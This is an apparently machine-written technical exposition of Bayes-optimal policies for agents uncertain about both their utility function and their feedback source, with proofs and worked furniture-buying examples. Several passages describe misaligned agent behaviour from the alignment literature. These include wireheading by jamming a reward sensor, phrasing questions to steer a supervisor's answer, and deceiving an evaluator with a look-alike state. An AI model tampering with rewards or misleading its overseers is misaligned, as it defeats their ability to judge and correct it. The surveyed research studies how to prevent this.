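# Bayes-optimal policies when both the utility function and the source of feedback are uncertain

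## The decision problem: what the agent knows, what is hidden and what it chooses

A Bayes-optimal policy is a rule for acting that does best on average over everything the agent is unsure of, with each possibility weighted by its probability. The most familiar case is an agent that knows its goal but not its surroundings. In a harder case, the agent must serve a utility function it does not know, and it can learn about that function only from feedback whose reliability it also does not know.

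Suppose an assistant is furnishing a house without knowing whether the owner likes plain or ornate furniture. The owner comments on each piece as it arrives. Most owners complain about what they dislike, but this one may instead complain about what he likes and praise what he dislikes. The assistant will deliver ten pieces, which the owner must then keep.

### The parts of the problem

Each delivery is an *action*. Everything the assistant sees or hears afterwards, including the owner's comment, is an *observation*. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, $h_t = a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t$. A *policy* $\pi$ gives an action for every possible history, so it specifies in advance what the assistant will do after praise, after one complaint or after several. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps over which the agent plans, which is ten in this example.

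A *utility function* $u$ assigns a number to each complete course of events $\omega$, with higher numbers being better. A course of events includes things the assistant never observes, such as whether the owner is comfortable in his chair. A *feedback process* $f$ gives the probability of each comment, given the utility function and the history. It is also called a human model when the feedback comes from a person. The probabilities depend on the history because the agent's own actions affect the feedback it receives. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils and phrases a question to its supervisor so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". An agent with the right feedback process would learn almost nothing from that answer.

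A *hypothesis* is one pair $(u, f)$ that might be the true one, and the *prior* $P(u,f)$ is the probability of each pair before any interaction. The agent's task is then to find

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(u,f)} P(u,f)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(\omega) \mid \pi, u, f\,\big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}[\dots]$ is the *expected utility* of the policy under one hypothesis, which is the average of $u$ over the courses of events that could follow if the agent used $\pi$ and that pair were true. The formula evaluates the policy under each hypothesis with that hypothesis's own utility function, then adds the results, weighted by the prior. It includes no separate reward for learning. A trial purchase that draws an informative comment is worth making only because the agent can use the comment when choosing later purchases.

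The sum adds numbers that come from different utility functions, so their scales matter. Multiplying $u$ by ten under the hypothesis that the owner likes plain furniture leaves that owner's preferences unchanged, but it makes the assistant lean towards plain furniture. Someone therefore has to choose the scales as well as the prior. To compare an agent's utility function with its designer's, Everitt and Hutter shift and rescale both to mean zero and variance one. This is a convention, and a different one could yield a different policy.

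### Why a prior over tastes is not enough

Suppose the assistant thinks it 60% likely that the owner prefers plain furniture and, independently, 80% likely that he is candid. A candid owner complains about a piece he dislikes with probability 0.9 and about a piece he likes with probability 0.1. For a contrary owner, these probabilities are swapped. The assistant delivers a plain sofa, and the owner complains.

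| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of this complaint | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes plain, candid | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.106 |
| Likes plain, contrary | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.239 |
| Likes ornate, candid | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.637 |
| Likes ornate, contrary | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The last column is the *belief*, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the history so far. Bayes' rule gives it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the chance of the complaint under that hypothesis, then dividing by the total, 0.452. The probability that the owner likes plain furniture falls from 0.60 to about 0.35. It would have fallen to 0.14 if the assistant had been certain that he was candid, and risen to 0.93 if the assistant had been certain that he was contrary. If candour and contrariness had been equally likely, it would have stayed at 0.60, because the complaint would have been equally likely under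 either taste. The agent therefore can't learn about taste from a complaint without assuming something about how complaints arise.

The assistant also cannot keep separate estimates of the owner's taste and candour, because the complaint makes these previously independent quantities dependent. If the owner does like plain furniture, he is now more likely than not to be contrary. Each hypothesis must therefore specify both his taste and his candour.

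No amount of feedback can distinguish some combinations of taste and feedback type. A candid owner who loves plain furniture and a contrary owner who loves ornate furniture are equally likely to complain about any given piece. The prior made the candid owner six times as likely as the contrary one, and the ratio will still be six to one after a thousand comments. Only another kind of observation, such as which chair the owner sits in, could change that ratio.

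All of this assumes a known prior, meaning that the agent can state the probabilities and calculate with them. The probabilities may be inaccurate, and the true pair may not even be among those the agent considers. Everitt and Hutter say they will not usually require the true environment to be among those their agent considers. For example, an assistant whose prior gives no probability to contrary owners still has a well-defined Bayes-optimal policy, but if its owner is contrary, that policy will furnish his house with things he dislikes.

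### How the formulation arose

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put forward an agent of this kind as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a reward signal. His complaint was that maximising reward is not a human goal, so that very capable agents built on it would often work at cross-purposes to people. A *value learner* instead holds probabilities over utility functions and revises them as its history grows. After history $h$ it takes the action

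$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h a) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h')\, u(h'),$$

where $h'$ runs over the full-length histories that could follow. As the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent weights each future twice: by its chance of bringing that future about, and by the probabilities over utility functions that would hold if that future came to pass. The second weighting is what makes learning worthwhile, since the agent plans with the knowledge it will have and not only with the knowledge it has.

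Dewey's formula does not specify $P(u \mid h')$. He writes that his agents can learn any utility function, provided that the designer supplies "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". A feedback process is one way to supply it. If a single joint distribution over utility functions, feedback processes and histories yields both $P(h' \mid ha)$ and $P(u \mid h')$, then Dewey's double sum is the objective above, written for an agent partway through a history. If a designer specifies the two separately and they are inconsistent, problems arise, as later work showed.

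In Dewey's formula utility depends on the agent's own record of actions and observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, was worried by utility that rests on observations, because an agent can tamper with those. He took up a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, the "delusion box", a device with which an agent can rewrite what it observes. They had argued that several standard kinds of agent would choose to use it. Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first infers from its history the most probable model $q$ of the environment, and then averages utility over the hidden states $z$ which that model might have passed through:

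$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

He compares this with his own concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, and he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness as he infers it, so he has every reason to avoid being deluded about them. In the furnished house, the assistant would value the owner's comfort and treat the owner's smile as a sign of it.

Hibbard's agent must still start with a specification of what to value before it has learned a model, and it fails if nothing in the learned model matches that specification. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples, which he says are not a general proof. His agent also keeps only the most likely model, whereas a fully Bayesian agent would average over models. The present formulation keeps only his domain for $u$, which consists of complete courses of events, including their hidden parts.

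*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) combines the two ideas. Its agent receives a reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function over states of the world. The danger is *wireheading*, where an agent tampers with its own reward signal. In a small chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it can also jam its reward sensor so that the sensor always reads 1. The agent gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and probability 1/3 to a rival function, under which a loss is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both.

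The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and jams the sensor, which then reads 1. Only the rival function gives 1 for a loss, so the agent takes the reading as proof of the rival function and values the plan at 1, against 0 for the neutral position. The agent correctly predicts that a jammed sensor will read 1, but it mistakenly interprets this feedback as if the sensor were working. A jammed sensor reads 1 whichever function is true, so the reading should leave the probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing is then worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$.

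Everitt and Hutter reach the same −1/3 with a different method. They allow the agent to take an action only if, for every possible reward, the probability it gives to observing that reward equals the probability that the true utility function assigns that value to the resulting state. They prove that, under this restriction, the agent values an action at its expected utility under the agent's prior, so it gains nothing from tampering. In a toy model with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, a reinforcement learner always chose a state with a corrupted sensor, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with uncorrupted sensors. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they left longer interactions to future work.

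They also considered the direct solution, which is to give the agent a joint distribution over utility functions, states, true rewards and observed rewards. They thought an agent that planned with this distribution would probably not wirehead at all, but they feared that in most settings nobody could specify the feedback process, meaning how observed reward depends on true reward. The objective assumes a prior over this process, so it assumes that someone has already completed the step they thought hardest.

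A separate line of work began with software that helps people with their tasks. In the 2007 conference paper *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled assistance as a POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden) in which the person's goal is hidden. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, named this class of problems hidden-goal MDPs. In the fuller 2014 journal version of the first paper, the person and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees everything except the goal, and it chooses each action based on the entire history, since any earlier move may be evidence about the goal. The person follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal and which serves as the feedback process. Fern and colleagues put a prior on this policy, with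 more weight on policies closer to rational, so that the assistant could learn quickly how a new user behaves.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second player, whereas Fern and colleagues had made the person part of the environment. Both players have the same reward function, which the person knows, and the person can choose to teach the robot. Problems of this form are now usually called assistance games, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) uses "assistance game" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" for the same thing. The reward function is drawn at the start of the game from a prior that both players know, so the prior is accurate by construction within the model, though nothing guarantees its accuracy outside the model.

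If the person's policy is fixed, the robot's best reply solves a single-agent POMDP, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) calls an assistance POMDP. If the person instead plans around the robot's beliefs, the meaning of each action depends on the person's whole policy, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies as distinctive of these games. The objective above belongs to the fixed case, but the agent also does not know which fixed process it faces.

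### Existence, computation and worth

In problems with finitely many actions, observations and steps, some policy provably attains the maximum, whatever the prior. Finding that policy is a separate problem. With two possible actions and two possible comments at each of ten steps, the assistant has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies to choose from, a number with 308 digits. This count does not prove the problem hard, since clever methods often avoid trying every option, so the evidence has to come from complexity theorems and from how actual algorithms have performed. An optimal policy can also exist but be impossible to compute. Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that plans against every computable environment, and, as Hibbard recounts, proved that it maximises expected value and that no computer can run it.

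Whether the policy is worth following depends on how well the prior matches the world, which a proof that the policy is optimal under that prior can't establish. Fern and colleagues reported two practical obstacles for their own assistants: finding the optimal policy generally takes a great deal of computation, and the designer often lacks accurate information about the person's behaviour and goals. Faster computers help only with the first problem. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant that treated a person who was still learning as a nearly perfect chooser could leave that person worse off than having no assistant.

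## The proof that a best policy exists after every history

Suppose the agent has finitely many actions, possible observations and hypotheses, and acts for a fixed number of steps $T$. Then a Bayes-optimal policy exists. To construct it, we assign a value to every complete history, use those values to choose the best last action after each possible history up to that point, and work backward in the same way to the first action.

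### Working backwards from the last step

Write $\theta$ for a hypothesis $(u,f)$. Each hypothesis implies a probability $P_\theta(o \mid ha)$ that observation $o$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. (If part of the world is hidden, this probability is an average over the hidden states that fit the history.) Bayes' rule turns the prior into a belief:

$$P(\theta\mid h_t)=\frac{P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P_\theta(o_i\mid h_{i-1}a_i)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^{t}P_{\theta'}(o_i\mid h_{i-1}a_i)}.$$

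The policy does not appear in this formula because its action probabilities depend only on the history, so they are the same under every hypothesis and cancel out. Two agents with the same prior and the same history therefore hold the same belief, even if they followed different policies.

After the last step there is nothing left to choose, so the value of a full-length history is its utility, averaged over the belief:

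$$V(h_T)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h_T)\;\mathbb{E}\big[u(\omega)\mid h_T,\theta\big].$$

The expectation covers whatever the agent never observed. The value of a shorter history is what the best next action yields on average:

$$V(h_t)=\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o\mid h_t a)\,V(h_t a o),\qquad P(o\mid h_t a)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h_t)\,P_\theta(o\mid h_t a).$$

The sum leaves out observations of probability zero. A finite list of numbers has a largest member, so some action attains the maximum. Repeating this step for every history of length $T-1$, then $T-2$, down to the empty history $h_0$, gives a best action after every history. This procedure is called *backward induction*.

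Written out in full, the value at the start alternates between maximising and averaging:

$$V(h_0)=\max_{a_1}\sum_{o_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{o_2}\cdots\max_{a_T}\sum_{o_T}P(o_1\dots o_T\mid a_1\dots a_T)\,V(h_T).$$

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives the same formula for agents that maximise reward, and points out that the order of the maxima and averages has to be chronological. The agent chooses $a_2$ after seeing $o_1$ and before seeing $o_2$, so the maximum over $a_2$ goes between the averages over $o_1$ and $o_2$.

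It remains to check that no other policy does better. Let $W^\pi(h)$ be the expected utility of following policy $\pi$ from history $h$ onwards. At length $T$ every policy has $W^\pi(h_T)=V(h_T)$. Suppose that $W^\pi\le V$ for all histories of length $t+1$. Then for any history of length $t$,

$$W^\pi(h_t)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h_t)\sum_o P(o\mid h_t a)\,W^\pi(h_t a o)\;\le\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid h_t)\sum_o P(o\mid h_t a)\,V(h_t a o)\;\le\;V(h_t).$$

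The first inequality follows from the assumption about longer histories. The second holds because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. Since $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$, the argument also covers policies that randomise, and it shows that randomising is never better than the best fixed choice. Both inequalities become equalities if the policy takes a maximising action after every history.

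Finally, $W^\pi(h_0)$ equals the original objective. Both are averages over hypotheses and histories. The objective weights each pair by $P(\theta)\,P(h\mid\pi,\theta)$, and backward induction weights it by $P(h\mid\pi)\,P(\theta\mid h)$, which is the same number by Bayes' rule.

### Keeping to the plan

A policy that is best at the outset is still best after any history $h$ that it reaches with probability $p>0$. Suppose a different continuation from $h$ would earn $\delta>0$ more expected utility. Then switching to that continuation at $h$, and following the original policy everywhere else, would raise the agent's expected utility at the outset by $p\delta$. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was best at the outset.

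This argument covers only the histories that the policy can reach. If the assistant's best policy begins with a plain sofa, its expected utility does not depend on what it would have done after an ornate one. But backward induction also finds a best action after the ornate sofa. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines an optimal policy as one that attains the highest possible value after every history, including those the policy would never reach.

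Some histories have probability zero whatever the agent does. If the owner comments on each piece under every hypothesis, for example, silence has probability zero. After a silence, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, so the agent has no belief from which to calculate. Its choice there has no effect on expected utility, so any action is compatible with optimality. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) leaves such histories out of its definition. A real owner may still fall silent, and the agent's policy, though it counts as optimal, then gives no reasoned basis for choosing an action.

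Ties between actions are easier to handle. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, after each possible history, the set of actions that attain the maximum is the same for every optimal policy. A policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from these sets. It may pick at random or always take the first action on the list.

Backward induction can work from a ranking alone, without numerical utilities. Colaço Carr and colleagues rank probability distributions over complete histories, and their proof holds if the ranking is complete, transitive and *consistent*. Consistency means that if one distribution is at least as good as another, mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportions does not reverse the order. One such ranking compares expected utilities and uses a second utility function only to break ties. No single reward function can express this ranking, but it still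 has an optimal policy.

Without consistency, an agent may have an orderly ranking and still have no optimal policy. One counterexample has two steps and two actions, 0 and 1. The agent wants to take action 1 as rarely as possible, unless it is certain to be on one particular branch, where it wants to take action 1 as often as possible. Chance decides the branch, so at the start the agent can't be certain which one it will be on, and the best plan is to avoid action 1 everywhere. Once it is on the special branch, the best continuation is to take action 1, so no policy is best at both moments. Expected utility rules this out because the value of one branch does not depend on what might have happened on the others.

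An agent can also abandon its plans if the weight it gives to each future step changes as time passes. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. It can collect a reward once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and higher each time it waits. At the first step it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it also considers the third, where the reward is higher, so it plans to wait again. It waits forever and earns nothing.

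They prove that plans stay consistent exactly when the weights an agent later gives to future times are proportional to the weights it gave those times at the start. A fixed final step $T$ satisfies this condition. An assistant that looked two deliveries ahead at every delivery would not, because it would be maximising a different sum each time.

### One policy for every hypothesis

A policy depends only on the history, so the agent must act the same way under any two hypotheses that have produced the same history so far. For example, it can treat an owner who likes plain furniture differently from one who likes ornate furniture only after the feedback has differed.

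Cohen's forum post *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* describes an agent that receives rewards from a human evaluator, who sees the same actions and observations as the agent. The agent doesn't know the evaluator's utility function or initial beliefs about the world. It assumes that the evaluator updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, samples a sequence of states from them, and reports the utility of that sequence as the reward. An evaluator with strange initial beliefs will misjudge what has happened and base rewards on that misjudgment, so the agent's uncertainty about those beliefs makes it uncertain about the feedback process. At the start, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility up to a fixed horizon.

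A reader of the post worked through a small case in the comments. The states are labelled from 0 to 10, and the agent can move to any state by choosing the action with the same label. Both the agent and the evaluator can see the label. The utility function is equally likely to be the sum of the labels visited or minus that sum. The agent starts in state 0 and acts twice.

| Policy | Utility if high labels are good | Utility if high labels are bad | Expected utility |
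|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, then 10 after a positive reward or 0 after a negative one | 15 | −5 | 5 |

Backward induction gives the last row. After action 5 and a positive reward, the agent is certain that high labels are good, so action 10 is best and the history is worth 15. After a negative reward, action 0 is best and the history is worth −5. Each reward has probability one half, so action 5 is worth 5 at the start.

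Any other non-zero first action is also worth 5. Its contribution is positive under one utility function and equally negative under the other, and it reveals the sign just as clearly. So ten first actions tie. Starting with 0 is worse, because the reward is 0 under both functions and the agent learns nothing.

One commenter at first objected that the evaluator made no difference, because the best actions for a given utility function and starting state are the same whoever the evaluator is. He withdrew the objection when he saw that the agent can't choose a separate policy for each case, since it needs the evaluator's rewards to find out which case it is in.

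Hutter expresses the effect of this restriction as an inequality: the Bayes-optimal policy earns no more than the average, over the prior, of what an agent could earn if it knew the truth from the start. In the example, an agent that knew the truth would earn 20 or 0, for an average of 10. The Bayes-optimal policy earns only 5 because its first action must be the same under both hypotheses.

Hutter also proves that no other policy does at least as well as the Bayes-optimal policy under every hypothesis and strictly better under at least one. If every hypothesis has positive prior probability, such a policy would have a higher weighted average than the Bayes-optimal policy, which already has the highest. Other policies can still do better under some hypotheses. For example, always choosing 10 earns 5 more than probing if high labels are good, but 15 less if they are bad.

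Cohen was interested in whether this agent would deceive its evaluator, and he conjectures that it would not. The agent's utility depends on the true state, not on the reward. The better the evaluator understands what is going on, the more the agent can learn about the utility function from the rewards, so it has a reason to keep the evaluator informed. In another example from the comments, the best state is worth 10 a step and a look-alike is worth −1. The agent could take a detour to the look-alike that would leave the evaluator 80% sure of being in the best state. Rewards would then average 7.8 a step. An agent that maximised reward would take the detour, but Cohen's agent would not, because it knows that the look-alike is worth −1.

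The conjecture is unproven and depends heavily on the assumed feedback process. The agent believes that people produce rewards by sampling from an explicit belief, but Cohen concedes that they don't.

### What the agent expects of its own belief

It may seem that an agent unsure of its utility function could arrange to receive convenient feedback, and so come to believe in a function that is easy to satisfy. A Bayesian agent cannot expect to succeed at this. Take any hypothesis and any action, and average the later belief over the observations that might follow:

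$$\sum_o P(o\mid ha)\,P(\theta\mid hao)=\sum_o P(\theta\mid h)\,P_\theta(o\mid ha)=P(\theta\mid h).$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1. So the expected later belief equals the present one, whichever action the agent takes. This also holds over several steps and under any policy.

In the sofa example, a complaint has probability 0.452 and would lower the belief that the owner likes plain furniture from 0.60 to about 0.35. Praise has probability 0.548 and would raise it to about 0.81. The average of these two updated beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of complaint and praise, is 0.60 again.

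The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule its name and illustrates it with the witch trials that the confessor Spee observed. Accusers took it as proof of guilt if the accused woman fled, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. If both outcomes were evidence of guilt, her accusers should have raised their probability of guilt before seeing which occurred. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) uses the rule to argue for Bayesian updating itself, on the grounds that merely contemplating possible outcomes adds no information and so should not change the probabilities.

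Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, prove the corresponding result for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking would earn the child 10 and medicine 1. If the parents are equally likely to both say "banker" or both say "doctor", the expected probability of "banker" stays at one half whichever parent the child asks. The result requires the right reward function to be a fact about the world that the answers reveal. If the child knows that the parents disagree and adopts whatever answer it gets, it can control the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

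The agent can choose how far its belief will spread. In the example with labelled states, action 0 leaves the belief at one half, while action 5 moves it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average belief is one half in both cases, but after action 5 the agent can act on what it has learned.

The averages also use the agent's own probabilities. Someone who knows that the owner likes plain furniture and is contrary would give a complaint probability 0.9, and so would expect the assistant's belief in plain furniture to fall from 0.60 to about 0.39. The rule therefore does not protect the assistant from being misled by a type of owner with low prior probability.

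### Agents that never stop

Backward induction has to start from a last step, so Lattimore and Hutter prove existence differently for an agent that has none. They assume finitely many actions and observations, and rewards between 0 and 1. They also require that, under every policy, the expected discounted reward still to come shrinks towards zero over time. Discount weights with a finite sum meet this requirement in every environment, while other weights meet it only in environments whose rewards dwindle. The usual weights are geometric, so a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1.

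Their agent sees its rewards, while the agent considered here doesn't know its utility function. The theorem still applies if utility is a discounted sum of amounts earned at each step, because the agent can replace each unknown amount with its average under the current belief. That average depends only on the history and the action, and using it leaves expected totals unchanged.

Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum over all policies. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share the same one. Keep those. Infinitely many of them also agree on what to do after each possible first observation, because there are only finitely many ways to assign actions to those observations. Keep those, and continue in the same way. The actions chosen this way define a limit policy. For any number of steps, policies arbitrarily late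 in the original sequence agree with the limit policy over all of those steps.

Policies that agree for a long time have almost the same value. With $\gamma=0.9$, everything the agent earns after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to a policy's value. The limit policy's value therefore equals the value that the sequence was approaching, so the limit policy is the best one. The first half of this argument uses a property called *compactness*, and the second half uses *continuity*.

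Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the result from discounted sums to any continuous utility function. Continuity here means that late enough events can change the utility only slightly. They add that, as in the finite case, a policy that is best at the start remains best at all later times, except on histories with probability zero.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

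With infinitely many actions, the proof can fail even for a single step. If action $n$ earns $1-1/n$, every action is worse than the next, so none is best. Lattimore and Hutter note that without finite action sets one has to settle for policies whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the supremum. Such a policy is usually good enough in practice, but it is not Bayes-optimal.

Even with only two actions, there may be no best policy if the agent can always gain by waiting. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent receives a single reward, of $1-1/t$, at the step $t$ when it first chooses action 1. Without discounting, the agent has to choose action 1 at some point to get any reward, but it would always do better to choose it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a best policy exists, which is to first choose action 1 at the fourth step.

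Unbounded utility is a bigger problem, because the expected utility may not exist. Suppose that for each positive integer $n$ some outcome has probability $2^{-n}$ and utility $2^n$. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum has no finite value. A prior avoids this if it makes extreme outcomes improbable enough, as one might hope a sensible prior would.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that a prior over all computable environments can't. He assumes that every such environment has positive probability, with a computable lower bound, and that utility is a computable and unbounded function of what the agent perceives. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, it is always undefined.

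The proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ computer programs outputs. This function exceeds every computable function infinitely often. A program that outputs a huge number can be used to define an environment with at least that utility, and the environment's probability shrinks no faster than some computable function of the program's position in the list. Infinitely many environments therefore have enough utility to outweigh their low probability, and each adds at least 1 to the sum. All of them are consistent with what the agent has seen so far, so experience never rules them out.

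de Blanc lists several ways out. The simplest is to bound the utility function. One can also consider fewer environments, or let utility depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem no longer applies and convergence depends on the function chosen. An agent with an unknown utility function has to take a little more care over bounds. Each candidate function may be bounded while the candidates as a group are not, as when the $n$th has prior probability $2^{-n}$ and reaches $2^n$. A single bound that holds for all the candidates prevents this.

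The proof also assumes that every hypothesis makes a prediction after every history. Agents like AIXI use computer programs as hypotheses, and some programs stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. After some histories, the predicted probabilities therefore add up to less than 1, and we have to choose how to interpret the missing probability.

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance of death, where the interaction ends and the agent keeps what it has earned. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of dying, and propose that it could equally well represent ignorance about what comes next. They then use the *Choquet integral* to value each policy as if the missing probability went to the worst possible continuation.

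Whether the agent interprets the end of predictions as death or as ignorance can reverse its preferences. In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, but each time it takes action 2, predictions stop with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. Step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has value 1 under either interpretation. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent should prefer action 1. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, since no smaller reward exists in this problem. Always taking action 2 then has value 4/3, so the agent should prefer action 2.

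The two interpretations agree whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward, which is probably why the choice between them attracted little notice. If utility is continuous, an optimal policy exists under both, but the two policies may differ. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they grant that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

### How long the calculation takes

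Hutter remarks that the agent can in principle find its optimal action when the probabilities are known and computable and the actions, observations and lifespan are finite. Backward induction takes far less computation than comparing policies one at a time. In the furnishing problem, with two actions and two comments at each of ten steps, there are $2^{1023}$ policies but only about 1.4 million histories, and an ordinary computer can calculate the value of every history in moments.

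Each additional delivery multiplies the number of histories by about four. Thirty deliveries give roughly $1.5\times10^{18}$ histories, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need nearly fifty years. Some of this work is unnecessary because different histories can lead to the same belief. For example, if the assistant has delivered several plain pieces, its belief depends on how many drew complaints, not on the order of the complaints. The existence proof does not use such regularities or guarantee that a given problem has any.

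## Small cases worked out exactly

If an agent needs to remember only its belief, and a few numbers describe that belief, we can often find the Bayes-optimal policy by hand.

### The belief in place of the history

In a POMDP, the hidden state changes probabilistically after each action, and the probability of each observation depends on that state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it gets there, but the other three squares look alike. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. If a move would take the robot into a wall, it stays where it is.

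At first the robot gives each non-goal square probability 1/3. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief over the four squares becomes (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the belief becomes (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). It is now probably at the eastern end, past the goal. To calculate the second belief it needed only the first belief, the latest move and the latest observation. In general, an agent with belief $b$ over hidden states $x$ that takes action $a$ and then observes $o$ has the new belief

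$$b'(x') = \frac{P(o\mid x',a)\sum_x P(x'\mid x,a)\,b(x)}{P(o\mid b,a)}.$$

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a *sufficient statistic* because, once the agent has it, no further detail about the past would improve its predictions or raise its expected reward.

Learning a utility function from feedback fits this form if the hypothesis is part of the hidden state. Let $x=(s,u,f)$, where $s$ is the physical situation. The situation changes as the agent acts, while $u$ and $f$ stay fixed. The person's comments are observations, with probabilities given by $f$, and the prior is the initial belief. *AssistanceZero* reports that Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 the equivalence mentioned earlier between assisting a person with a fixed policy and solving a POMDP. Their result concerns one known human policy, but an agent unsure which of several fixed policies the person follows can add a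 label for the policy to the hidden state.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) models an assistant that advises a person. One hidden parameter determines what the person wants, another determines the person's biases, and each has its own prior. After each decision the person makes, the assistant calculates how likely that decision was under every combination of the two parameters and updates its beliefs about both.

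The reduction saves work only if $s$ is small. If the owner becomes irritable after three questions, $s$ must include the number of questions so far. If utility is a sum of amounts earned at each step, the agent can add them up as it goes. But if the worth of a room depends on the order in which the furniture arrived, $s$ must record that order. In the worst case, $s$ must record the whole history, and the reduction saves no work.

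With $k$ steps to go, and utility that adds up over steps, the value of a belief is

$$V_k(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_x b(x)\,R(x,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{k-1}(b^{ao})\Big],$$

where $R(x,a)$ is the utility earned at this step and $b^{ao}$ is the updated belief. This is the backward induction of the previous section, with beliefs where the histories were.

### When only inference is left

Suppose that feedback is free, arrives whatever the agent does, and is followed by a single choice. There is then nothing to plan. The agent updates its belief and takes the action with the highest utility averaged over that belief,

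$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid h)\,U_\theta(a),$$

where $U_\theta(a)$ is the expected utility of $a$ under hypothesis $\theta$.

In the sofa example, a complaint lowered the probability that the owner likes plain furniture to about 0.35. If the assistant must now choose a table, and the right style is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, an ornate table has an expected utility of about 3.1. Suppose instead an unwanted ornate table is worth −30, because nobody will take it back. The owner still probably prefers the ornate table, but its expected utility is now about −3.8, so it is better to buy no table.

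*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates the familiar result that if an agent can learn nothing more about its reward function, it acts as it would if it were certain of the average reward function under its current beliefs.

Free feedback does not remove the need for planning when actions have lasting effects. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an agent that can learn nothing about the true reward function before a time $t$ and then learns it completely. Nothing that the agent does affects what it learns, but its early actions affect what it can do with the knowledge. Without discounting, and if $\bar R$ is the average reward function and $V_\theta$ the value of acting when $\theta$ is known, the agent should maximise

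$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i<t}\bar R(s_i)+\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,V_\theta(s_t)\Big].$$

Suppose the assistant will learn the owner's taste tomorrow, and each taste is equally likely. Today it can paint the dining room a colour worth 1 to either kind of owner, but that colour rules out an ornate table. If it paints, it can expect 1 today and 5 tomorrow, for a total of 6, because half the time the owner will want a table that no longer suits the room. If it waits, it can expect 10. An assistant that maximises only the average utility of today's action would therefore paint, even though waiting is better under the full objective.

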